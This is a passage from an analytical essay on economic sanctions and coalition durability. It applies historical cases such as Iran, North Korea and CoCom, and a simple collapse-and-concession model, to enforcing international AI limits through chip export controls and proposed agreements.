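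That was the day Israel began a 12-day war on Iran, which the United States joined. A second war followed in February 2026. The strikes in the first war destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). In Schelling's terms this was brute force, and within days it did damage to the known plants that two decades of sanctions had not. But Iran has not told the IAEA what became of the uranium, and in the quarter before November 2026 inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

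Force also made inspection harder. *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (Ardent, 2026) relays Iran's argument that inspectors' findings could reach the United States and help it choose targets. The argument is self-serving, since Iran had restricted inspections years before anyone bombed it, but a government that expects more strikes does have a reason to hide things. In the September debate, Britain accused Iran of accelerating enrichment, even though the strikes had hit its known plants. Without inspectors, outsiders cannot confirm or refute the accusation, or usefully estimate breakout time, which depends on how many centrifuges survive and where the uranium is.

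Iran has not built a nuclear weapon in the twenty years since the Council first sanctioned it, but it's hard to say how much the sanctions contributed. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in 2003, three years before any UN sanctions. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand centrifuges around 2010. The deal, the strikes and the Iranian leadership's own caution also mattered.

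Nobody outside North Korea knows how fast its program would have grown with free access to foreign parts and money, so a comparable estimate of the time gained isn't possible. Sanctions may have kept the arsenal smaller, but they didn't keep it too small to threaten the country's neighbors and the United States.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk advise against sanctions when the coalition behind them is unstable, which is good advice but hard to apply in advance. The Council adopted every major resolution on North Korea from 2006 to 2017 unanimously, and Russia and China voted for all four rounds of sanctions on Iran. In 2010 there was little reason to expect that a war in Ukraine would lead Russia to buy North Korean shells. The IAEA board's referral of Iran to the Council in 2006 led to sanctions within the year. When the board next referred Iran, in September 2026, observers saw the step as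 largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) explains.

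## How long each aim needs a coalition to hold

Libya handed over the two Lockerbie suspects in April 1999, when the coalition against it was already weakening. As Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe, Libya had rallied the Organization of African Unity and the Arab League against the UN sanctions, and some African leaders had begun flying to Tripoli in defiance of the air embargo. The sanctions might not have survived another two or three years, but after the handover they didn't need to, because Libya could not take the suspects back. Governments that embargo parts for a weapons program never reach such a point, because the target can start buying parts again as soon as they stop.

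### What has to last

To coerce a target, a coalition must keep up the pressure, or at least keep the target believing it will continue, until the target concedes. Rulers may endure severe hardship if they expect the coalition to collapse within a year, but give in during the first month if they expect it to hold for ten. Biersteker and van Bergeijk think that when targets can see that the senders disagree, they are more likely to wait or to widen the disagreement, as Libya did.

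After the target concedes, how long the coalition has to last depends on whether the target can undo its concession. A government that has shut a reactor can restart it, so the senders need a credible threat to reimpose sanctions for as long as a restart would matter. Maintaining the threat costs less than maintaining the sanctions because trade resumes. But the resumed trade creates exporters who will lobby against a second embargo.

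The senders must also be able to lift the sanctions, or the target gains nothing by conceding. Coalitions are bad at lifting them together. More than 50 of the 109 countries in sanctions data from GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, faced several senders at once, and those senders lifted their sanctions in the same year in less than a third of cases (GIGA 2019).

When sanctions aim to constrain, the coalition has to hold for as long as the activity is dangerous and the target still wants to pursue it. An outside event may end the need for sanctions, as Savimbi's death did in Angola, but the shortages they cause do not make the target lose interest.

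Senders, by contrast, send a signal on the day they impose sanctions, but the audience keeps watching afterward. If a sender drops a costly trade ban after six months even though the target has changed nothing, observers have reason to doubt that it would accept much larger losses to defend the norm. Lifting sanctions also sends a signal. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) argues that it marks a return to normal relations, which is why governments fight over it even when little trade is at stake.

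A sanction can still work as a signal with very little enforcement. The EU has formally had an arms embargo on China since the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, but GIGA reports that it has practically no effect on European arms sales there. Although the embargo is useless as a constraint, it still has some meaning as a condemnation, if only because lifting it would cause a row.

### The evidence that coercion works early

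*Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2012) sorted the post-1945 sanctions in Hufbauer's database by how long they lasted.

| Length of the sanctions | Share of all successes | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 41% | 17% |
| 1 to 2 years | 14% | 6% |
| 2 to 3 years | 9% | 15% |
| Over 3 years | 37% | 62% |

(The paper labels its last group "> 4 years", but the shares add up to about 100 percent, so the group must include everything over three.)

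The 41 percent in the first row is the share of successful sanctions that succeed within a year, not the share of all sanctions. Assume that a third of all sanctions succeed, which is roughly the rate in this database. Out of 100 cases, 33 then succeed at some point, about 14 of them in the first year. Another 11 fail and end in that year, which leaves 75. About five of those 75 succeed in the second year, or 6 percent, and about three of the remaining 66 or 67 succeed in the third, or 4 to 5 percent. The chance that coercion succeeds in any given year therefore falls quickly, although about 12 of the 33 successes come after the third year.

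Part of this pattern comes from how researchers count cases. Success ends sanctions, while senders can leave failed sanctions in place for decades, so failures will tend to look long whatever effect duration has on the target. Some sanctions listed as failures in the table were also still in force and might yet have succeeded. Dizaji and van Bergeijk acknowledge this and point to more detailed statistical work that found no difference between finished and ongoing cases.

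The falling success rate has two possible explanations. Targets may become harder to coerce as they adapt, or they may differ from the start, so that the weak-willed ones give in early and the stubborn ones remain. Suppose half of all targets concede at a steady rate and the other half never will. The success rate among the remaining targets would fall every year even though no target had changed. The explanation affects the advice to a sender. If targets adapt, waiting makes a target harder to move, but if they only differ, a sender facing a persuadable target loses nothing by keeping sanctions in place.

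Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, pooled 37 studies, 15 of which covered duration. After correcting for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results, they still found that shorter sanctions were associated with success. However, 84 percent of the duration estimates came from versions of Hufbauer's database, so the studies mostly reanalyze the same cases. *Biased Sanctions?* compared editions of that database and found that the changes between them had made success easier to find and that part of the bias was related to duration. Van Bergeijk also co-wrote the original paper and the chapter with Biersteker that popularized its figures, so the sources are less independent than they look.

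*On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (2023) checks this pattern against a different database, which covers 539 sanctions that began between 1994 and 2018. The chance of compliance again seemed to fall with time, but many of the differences between periods were not statistically significant. The tendency for sanctions to succeed early is probably real but weaker than the usual figures suggest.

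### How targets adapt

Dizaji and van Bergeijk explain the pattern with a textbook model of trade. Suppose a country exports oil and imports wheat. On the first day of a complete embargo, it has far too much oil and too little wheat, because its workers and equipment are in the oilfields. It is worse off than if it had never traded. Over the following years, people plant wheat, and living standards partly recover, to the level of a country that had always fed itself.

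Older models compared only the two end points. Let *F* be the target's well-being under free trade, *A* its well-being without trade, and *N* what it gains from the forbidden policy. The target complies if *F* > *A* + *N*. In these models the three values are fixed, so sanctions work at once or never. In a model that includes the adjustment, the pain is greatest at the beginning, before anyone has planted wheat. Compliance also becomes less attractive later, because a return to free trade would ruin the new wheat farmers and force the country to reorganize a second time.

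Biersteker and van Bergeijk add a political effect. Once the adjustment is under way, the economy starts growing again, though from a lower level, and people begin to think the worst is over.

*Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2013) looked for these effects in Iran. It treated sanctions as a sudden fall in oil and gas income and estimated how such falls affect the economy and the political system. A loss of income pushed Iran toward democracy, but the effect was significant only in the first two years and reversed after six or seven. The paper tests sanctions only loosely, because oil income can also fall with the world market and the political outcome it measures is a democracy score rather than nuclear policy. The working paper also had at most 48 yearly observations.

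Based on this work, VoxEU's *Could Iranian sanctions work?* predicted that sanctions could soften Iran's position only in the short run. The 2015 nuclear deal came nine years after the first UN sanctions but only three years after the EU's oil embargo, so whether the prediction was right depends on which of these dates one counts from.

### How senders give up

Researchers have studied the collapse of coalitions much less than the resistance of targets. *On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* allows a crude estimate of how often each side gives in. The 539 sanctions it covers lasted 4.75 years on average, or about 2,560 years in total. By 2018, 362 of them had ended, 76 percent because the target complied and the rest because the sender gave up. For every hundred years of sanctions, then, targets complied about 11 times and senders gave up three or four times.

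These rates overstate how often coercion works, because the study counts partial successes and negotiated settlements as compliance. In its own data, GIGA finds that less than half of sanctions end with even some compliance. GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions* puts complete acquiescence at less than a third. Targets give in three times as often as senders do, or less often, depending on how compliance is defined.

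*The termination of international sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) found that targets are more likely to comply when their economies are weak and their politics unstable, while senders are more likely to capitulate after a change of leadership or when they are politically close to the target. In 2009, for example, President Obama's new administration lifted sanctions on 44 countries that had refused to promise Americans immunity from the International Criminal Court. His predecessor had imposed them more than six years earlier. In a coalition of democracies, an election could change at least one member's leader nearly every year.

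UN sanctions are the least likely to end in capitulation by the sender, according to *On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*. One reason is that lifting sanctions with no expiry date usually takes a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto. But states may not enforce the sanctions that a veto preserves, as North Korea shows. Statistics on when senders formally lift sanctions therefore miss many of the collapses in enforcement that matter when the aim is to constrain.

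Attia and Grauvogel (2023), in *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, found that sanctions last longer when senders set up bodies to monitor them, and end sooner when the terms for ending them are clear. The first finding may arise because senders create monitoring bodies for problems they already expect to last. Still, a coalition that wants to constrain its target would do well to invest in monitoring, while one that wants a concession has more use for clear terms.

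### A model of collapse and concession

A simple model shows how differently the aims depend on a coalition's durability. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are assumptions.

Suppose the coalition collapses at a constant rate of *h* a year. If *h* is 0.1, it has roughly a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year and lasts ten years on average. While it holds, the target concedes at a rate of *c* a year. Coercion succeeds if the target concedes before the coalition collapses, which happens with probability *c*/(*c* + *h*). For *c* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.1, this probability is 67 percent, and the target concedes or the coalition collapses after 3.3 years on average.

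If the target adapts, so that *c* starts at 0.2 but decays at a rate of 0.4 a year, *c* falls to 0.06 after three years. Over an unlimited time the rates add up to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the chance that the target ever concedes is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent, even if the coalition never collapses. The chance of success in the first year is 15 percent, close to the 14 percent that follows from Hufbauer's data. After that, the real rate falls faster than the model's for a while, but late successes are more common than the model predicts.

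Denial is simpler because no decision by the target can end it early and successfully. The coalition has to survive for all *T* years, which has probability e^(−*hT*). The expected number of years of denial in that time is (1 − e^(−*hT*))/*h*. The table compares the aims over ten years.

| Collapse rate *h* | Coercion succeeds, constant *c* | Coercion succeeds, falling *c* | Denial lasts all 10 years | Expected years of denial |
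|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 28% | 14% | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 32% | 37% | 6.3 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 35% | 61% | 7.9 |
| 0 | 100% | 39% | 100% | 10 |

If the target adapts, a more durable coalition helps coercion only a little. Replacing a coalition that lasts five years on average with one that lasts forever raises the chance of winning a concession from 28 to 39 percent. The same change raises the chance of sustaining denial for ten full years from 14 to 100 percent. A sender that wants a concession should therefore focus mostly on imposing severe sanctions at the start, while one that wants denial should focus on keeping its partners.

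The comparison overstates coercion's chances when the target can reverse its concession. If the senders need ten years of compliance, and the target will cheat as soon as the threat to reimpose sanctions disappears, the coalition must last until the concession and then another ten years. With constant *c* and *h* = 0.1, the chance of both is 67 percent of 37 percent, or about 25 percent, which is lower than the chance for denial. A threat may be easier to sustain than an embargo, which would improve the odds, but a short-lived coalition is enough for coercion only when the target can't reverse its concession.

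The model also treats a coalition as a single thing that either holds or collapses. If any one of five countries can break an embargo by leaving, and each leaves independently at a rate of 2 percent a year, then *h* is 0.1. Each additional indispensable supplier makes denial less durable. The target can also end denial by learning to make the product itself. If that happens at a rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of ten full years of denial drops from 37 to 22 percent, even though the coalition is no weaker.

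### What a delay is worth

Whether a 37 percent chance of lasting ten years is good enough depends on what the senders need. If each year without the forbidden activity is worth about the same to them, the relevant figure is the 6.3 years they can expect on average. That is nearly two-thirds of the ten they wanted and might be an excellent result for an embargo. If anything short of ten years is useless, the relevant figure is the 37 percent chance, and raising it to 90 percent would take a coalition with a collapse rate of about 1 percent a year.

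Many real situations are somewhere in between. Suppose the senders need three years to build a defense against the weapon they are trying to delay. A coalition with *h* = 0.1 has a 74 percent chance of lasting that long, and its collapse in year four does them no harm. But if nobody builds the defense during those three years, denial only postpones the problem.

If an embargo leaks, the delay it causes can also be shorter than the time the coalition holds. For example, if higher prices stretch a two-year project to six years, the embargo delays it by at most four years, and a coalition that holds for twenty years delays it no longer than one that holds for six.

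### CoCom, 1949–1994

The United States and its allies maintained a technology embargo on the Soviet bloc for more than four decades through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). According to the National Academies' study of American export controls, *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the main purpose was to "prevent or delay" improvements in Soviet-bloc and Chinese military capabilities. NATO could not match the Warsaw Pact soldier for soldier, so it relied on better equipment. This was constraint with a forgiving standard of success, because the West only had to stay ahead in technology rather than hold the Soviet Union below a fixed level.

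CoCom had no treaty and no power to enforce its decisions. Its members probably never even put the founding agreement in writing, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. American aid held the members together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2 billion and the trade had grown to nearly $2.5 billion. Under American law, allies that sold forbidden goods to the East could lose their aid, but Washington never imposed that penalty.

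The members argued constantly about what to forbid. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. After the war the Europeans wanted more trade, and the list shrank to 170 items by August 1954 and 118 by July 1958. It later settled at around 150. For several years, until 1957, the members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union.

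They also made exceptions, which required unanimous consent. The value of approved exceptions rose from $8 million in 1968 to $214 million in 1977. The United States had the strictest national list, but it asked for about half of the exceptions in the 1970s, probably because American companies made so many of the computers that Eastern buyers wanted.

This flexibility made the embargo leakier but probably also kept it going, because a government that can sell some of what it wants has less reason to leave the coalition. If that's right, the coalition partly chooses *h*, and a sender can make the coalition last longer by forbidding less.

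The most famous violation came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could shape propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter and so harder to track. The exporters had described them as a simpler model, and the sale came to light only after a former employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to CoCom in 1985. It is disputed how much the machines helped, since Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. But the case shows that a nearly complete embargo can achieve little when the target needs only a handful of machines.

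The scandal did make the members more serious. In January 1988 they set up a group to agree on common standards for licensing and enforcement, and in 1990 they promised to meet those standards by April 1991. They were still working on this after forty years. Meanwhile, newly industrializing countries outside CoCom were learning to make the controlled goods. The United States signed an agreement with South Korea in 1987, but the National Academies found that outsiders faced no real penalty for refusing to cooperate. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique written while CoCom still existed, called the attempt to control the spread of powerful computers and machine tools "increasingly futile".

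Estimates of what the embargo achieved differ because they measure different things. Adler-Karlsson's 1968 estimate of a half-year delay refers to Soviet development as a whole, and the effect on particular technologies could have been larger. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc had its first copies around 1972. But central planning, poor manufacturing and the decision to copy old designs would have kept Soviet computing behind anyway, so CoCom cannot account for all eight years. Jamestown Foundation (2023) considers the controls successful, but adds that the Soviet and Chinese economies had largely isolated themselves from the West by choice. The allies gave up little trade, which made the embargo easier to maintain.

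The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb, launched the first satellite and built thousands of nuclear missiles under the CoCom embargo. The embargo failed at full prevention within a decade, but it did better at its own aim of keeping the Soviet Union behind, because Western technology kept improving and each year of delay preserved some of the lead.

A coalition with a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year (*h* = 0.1) would have about a 1 percent chance of lasting 44 years, as CoCom did, so CoCom's collapse rate was almost certainly lower. At 2 percent a year, the chance is about 41 percent. But CoCom was unusual. People study it partly because it lasted, and its members shared an enemy that had tanks in East Germany.

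CoCom also outlasted its enemy, the Soviet Union, which dissolved in December 1991, more than two years before CoCom disbanded on March 31, 1994. According to *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, an encyclopedia article, CoCom's members kept many of the restrictions until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced them in 1996. Wassenaar also has common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each member decides for itself what to sell, and none can veto another's exports.

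## Whether AI enforcement aims at denial or at behavior change

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how powerful AI systems may become and punishes violations. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights and democracy and provides no sanctions. The United States and China have been pursuing cooperation on AI risks, according to IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026), but they have not agreed on enforceable limits.

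The evidence has to come instead from governments' existing export controls on AI chips and from researchers' proposals for dealing with anyone who builds forbidden AI. The chip controls are the closest thing to a large-scale test of denying compute, although they don't enforce anything China has promised.

### What American chip controls are for

The current controls began on October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips and develop AI for uses that harmed American security. Its examples included designing nuclear weapons, speeding up military decisions and monitoring Chinese citizens. Companies needed a license to send such chips to China, and the bureau reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. It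 also restricted the machines for making advanced chips, because a buyer that can't import a chip may try to make it.

This is constraint, because the bureau, in explaining its purposes, made no demand that China could meet to get the controls lifted. The bureau also condemned human rights abuses, which adds a signal. But ending surveillance would presumably not have restored China's access, since the bureau also objected to China's military modernization.

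The controls have since changed direction several times. In November 2023 the bureau extended the license requirement to Chinese-owned companies outside China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later, amid protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

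The clearest loosening came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers have to certify that exports won't delay American orders and that China will receive no more than half as many units of a product as American customers. The stated aim was to maintain America's "technological superiority".

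A government that wants to stay ahead, as CoCom's members did, can sell chips to its rival as long as it keeps better ones or more of them. But a coalition that wants to keep a country from training models above a fixed size has to sell that country very few chips or monitor how it uses them. So although both policies aim at constraint, the January rule would make little sense as a way to enforce an AI agreement.

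In November 2026 the bureau tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in foreign data centers, which gave them the computing power without importing the hardware. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions in this way. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.)

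The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a measure of the chips' combined speed), or about 760 H200s. The bureau also added license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

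This rule again constrains China, but it coerces the foreign data centers. Those that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. The threat should be fairly effective, because a data center in Malaysia needs American chips more than it needs any particular customer.

### Chips as a bargaining counter

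China's foreign ministry condemned the November rule, and *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* describes the ministry's complaint as an accusation of economic coercion. The rule isn't coercion in the consortium's sense, because the official text contains no demands on China. The politics around it are less clear. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the administration issued the rule just as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping. Stan (2026) notes in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that a deadline for a minerals deal was also approaching. IANS describes an administration divided over how far to restrict China's access to technology.

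The United States has traded access to chips for concessions before. In July 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip it had restricted in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had used the H20 as leverage in trade talks, where it wanted Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

Using chip access to obtain minerals from China is coercion, but the demand has nothing to do with AI. If China agrees and gets the chips, its developers gain computing power and have no new reason to be careful with it. China also learns that its access depends more on American trade policy than on anything its AI companies do. This would make it harder for the United States to offer chips later in exchange for China keeping an AI agreement.

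The November rule gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, as Wang (2026) points out in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*. An official could use that discretion to deny chips strictly or to make deals.

### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI are fairly consistent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if American companies stopped. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at around seven months.

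The controls might have caused all of this gap or very little of it, since American companies also have more money and started earlier. But unless Chinese companies would otherwise have been ahead, more than three years of controls can't have set them back by much more than seven months. That is close to Adler-Karlsson's half-year estimate for the effect of CoCom, though half a year matters more in AI than it did in the Soviet economy.

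The remote-access rule may have a larger effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter said the company expected that interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

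This forecast comes from unnamed sources and could mean two different things. If Moonshot's research slows to half its current speed while its American rivals continue as before, it falls another six months behind every year. But if the company keeps improving its methods at the same pace and only releases models less often, its newest model will be about six months old on average instead of three, so it would fall three more months behind and stay there. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a possible gap of up to nine months, which is closer to the second reading.

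Chinese companies also face obstacles other than chip shortages. Z.AI, another developer, missed its planned November 2026 release of a model with roughly three trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One of the sources blamed this partly on American companies' defenses against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The same source said the new chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model a quarter of that size and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that's true, Z.AI is a good example of a target adapting to a shortage.

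There are early signs that suppliers are complying. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centers have approached American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7 percent within weeks, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. A loss of Chinese customers would lower the price, but the price of a scarce, popular chip can move by 7 percent for many reasons.

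On the consortium's scale, renting chips abroad because they can't be imported would score a 3 for constraint, since the target has rerouted its trade. If delays like the one Moonshot expects became common, a 4 would be reasonable, and the controls would count as effective even though Chinese companies would still be training some of the world's most capable models. That may be acceptable to a government that wants a lead, but not to a coalition that wants nobody to train such models.

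### What proposed agreements would do to a violator

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and puts large groups of AI chips under supervision.

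In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival powers to deter one another without relying on a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any project that could give one country dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap training compute, and asks when they should relax the cap.

| Proposal | Target | Response | Type of response and main aim |
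|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Countries outside the agreement | Export controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them | Supply cut (constrain) |
| Scher and colleagues | Violators | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, and sabotage or force as a last resort | Supply cut, penalty and threat (constrain and coerce) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rival powers | Threat to sabotage a dangerous project | Threat (coerce) |
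| Hendrycks and colleagues | Terrorists and small pariah states | Tracking chips and stopping smugglers | Supply cut (constrain) |
| Finke, pessimistic case | Members | Damage to reputation, perhaps sanctions or referral to the Security Council | Mostly declaration (signal) |
| Finke, optimistic case | Members | Other members withhold the keys to the violator's AI hardware | Supply cut (constrain) |

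The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed. Its Executive Council could require a violator to accept more monitoring or give up hardware. It could also call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before taking Protective Actions.

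A country that used force would have to announce what would make it stop. It would have to stop once the coalition had certified that the forbidden activity had ended, or once the violator had verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips. The first condition is a change of behavior and the second is a loss of capability. Scher and colleagues accept either, which makes sense if the only goal is to prevent superintelligence, since it then doesn't matter whether a government is unwilling to build it or unable to.

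The draft is much more restrictive than American export policy. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires supervision for any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The American remote-access rule lets a data center provide a Chinese company with nearly 50 times that much computing power before the rule's own requirement applies, since the H200 is about as fast as the H100. If 760 H200s ran at 40 percent of their top speed for standard 16-bit training, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in under six weeks. A threshold that protects an American lead can therefore be far too high to enforce a ban like the draft's.

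Under the draft's enforcement provisions, the Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and could order a special inspection of a suspected site only by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, a weakness similar to the veto in the Security Council. To get around this, the draft lets each country gather its own intelligence and allows any member to take Protective Actions on credible evidence. The Executive Council would review those actions afterward. So against the two leading AI powers, the draft ultimately depends on the threat of sabotage or war.

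For great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues also aim at behavior change. They write that deterrence "constrains the intent of superpowers", but in the consortium's terms a threat that works on intent is coercion. It resembles Pape's coercion by denial, because the threat is to make the project fail rather than to hurt the population. The threat works if a government believes it and doesn't start the project. If the government starts anyway and its rivals wreck its data centers, they have used brute force rather than coercion.

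Finke is less confident that members could put much pressure on a great power. If they don't hold the keys to each other's hardware, he expects the material pressure to be minor and thinks the main reason to comply would be the damage to a violator's reputation. Even that incentive depends partly on whether countries with advanced AI still gain much from trading with those without it, which Finke considers uncertain.

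A country might also withdraw legally from the agreement before doing what it forbids. Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a data center for frontier AI took around four months. He is considering a member that needs to stay ahead of a non-member that suddenly acquires enough chips. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must remove its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. This would reduce the country's supply of chips, but only if it cooperates, and a government leaving to build superintelligence would have strong reasons not to.

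### The case for denial

AI chips are unusually well suited to an embargo because so few companies make them that a coalition could count new chips at the factory. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their role to that of uranium in the nuclear age. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, since they have to be manufactured, while North Korea and Iran had uranium deposits of their own.

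The quantities also help, since frontier training needs thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 would cost more than $300 million, and they would need a large building and a great deal of electricity. A militia can hide a shipment of rifles much more easily. The Toshiba case is less worrying here because the Soviet Union needed only a handful of milling machines.

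Denial also works on people who can't be persuaded. Some leaders of governments or companies might believe that superintelligence would be good for the world, or that they alone could control it. Threatening them with a travel ban seems pointless, but they can't train a large model without chips.

Speed is another reason to prefer denial. In Hufbauer's database, about 14 percent of sanctions succeed within a year. If that rate is steady over the year, sanctions would have around a 4 percent chance of stopping a three-month training run before it finished. Governments that had agreed on the penalties beforehand could act faster, and the threat of sanctions might prevent some runs from starting. But a coalition that relied on ordinary economic pressure would usually be too late.

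A supply cut that begins after a violation would come too late to stop it. By the time anyone discovers a forbidden training run, the violator already has the chips for it, and an embargo can limit only what the violator does next. Giumelli's warning about stockpiled weapons applies especially strongly here. For denial to stop the first violation, the coalition must keep chips from the target beforehand, or be able to disable or seize the chips it already has.

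### The case for changing behavior

The United States and China, the two countries whose violations would matter most, already have large numbers of chips. The United States has the leading chip designers and most of the world's AI computing power. Taiwan, which makes the chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced machines for producing them, could in principle cut off new supplies, but both depend on the United States for their security, so it's hard to imagine them doing so. China has less computing power but makes some AI chips of its own, and it could retaliate by withholding minerals. A coalition could slow either country down, but to stop it without going to war, the coalition would have to convince that country's leaders that continuing was a mistake.

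Members of an agreement would also want to bring a violator back into it. The agreement is meant to keep every country below a limit, and a country under permanent embargo has no reason to respect the limit or let in inspectors. Iran restricted inspections after it lost its sanctions relief, and by late 2026 outsiders could no longer say where its uranium was. A country that had hidden its chips would be at least as hard to monitor.

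An embargo also cannot stop research. Better training methods let a developer do more with the same chips, so Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research. They would enforce the ban through domestic penalties, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, which are meant to change what people choose to do. Enforcement against most violations by companies would also aim to change behavior. If a company in a member country trained a forbidden model, its own government could fine it or arrest its managers, which is simpler than an international embargo as long as that government wants the agreement to work.

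*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that an agreement would probably need little enforcement. On this view, a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that governments would rather all hold back than win. Each would race only because it expected the others to, which the paper calls a trust dilemma.

An example with invented numbers shows what this assumes. Suppose a government values the possible outcomes as follows:

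- 10 if both sides hold back
- 6 if it races and the other side holds back
- 2 if both race
- 0 if it holds back and the other side races

Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the government should hold back whenever *p* is greater than one-third. Reasonable confidence that the other side will hold back is enough, without a threat of punishment, and inspections can provide that confidence.

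Now suppose the government's leaders think they could control superintelligence and value racing alone at 15. Racing is then better for them whatever the other side does. If they are certain the other side will hold back, only an expected penalty worth more than 5 would deter them. The penalty needed therefore depends on what leaders believe about winning.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is persuasive for governments that accept its account of the danger, and a government that signed a strict agreement would probably accept it at the time. But leaders and their beliefs about AI change. Scher and colleagues want strong enforcement partly to deter countries that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence. An agreement meant to last for decades should not assume that all its members will keep agreeing about the risk.

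The two sides of this debate are mostly right, but about different targets. Denial is the better aim for countries and groups that don't yet have many chips, and a coalition that included both the United States and China could probably keep most of them short of chips for some time. For the United States and China themselves, the aim has to be compliance. Chinese companies' current difficulties strengthen the case for denying chips to those with few more than they weaken the case for seeking compliance from the two powers, because they show that one supplier can slow a great power down but not that it can stop one.

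### Lifting denial in return for compliance

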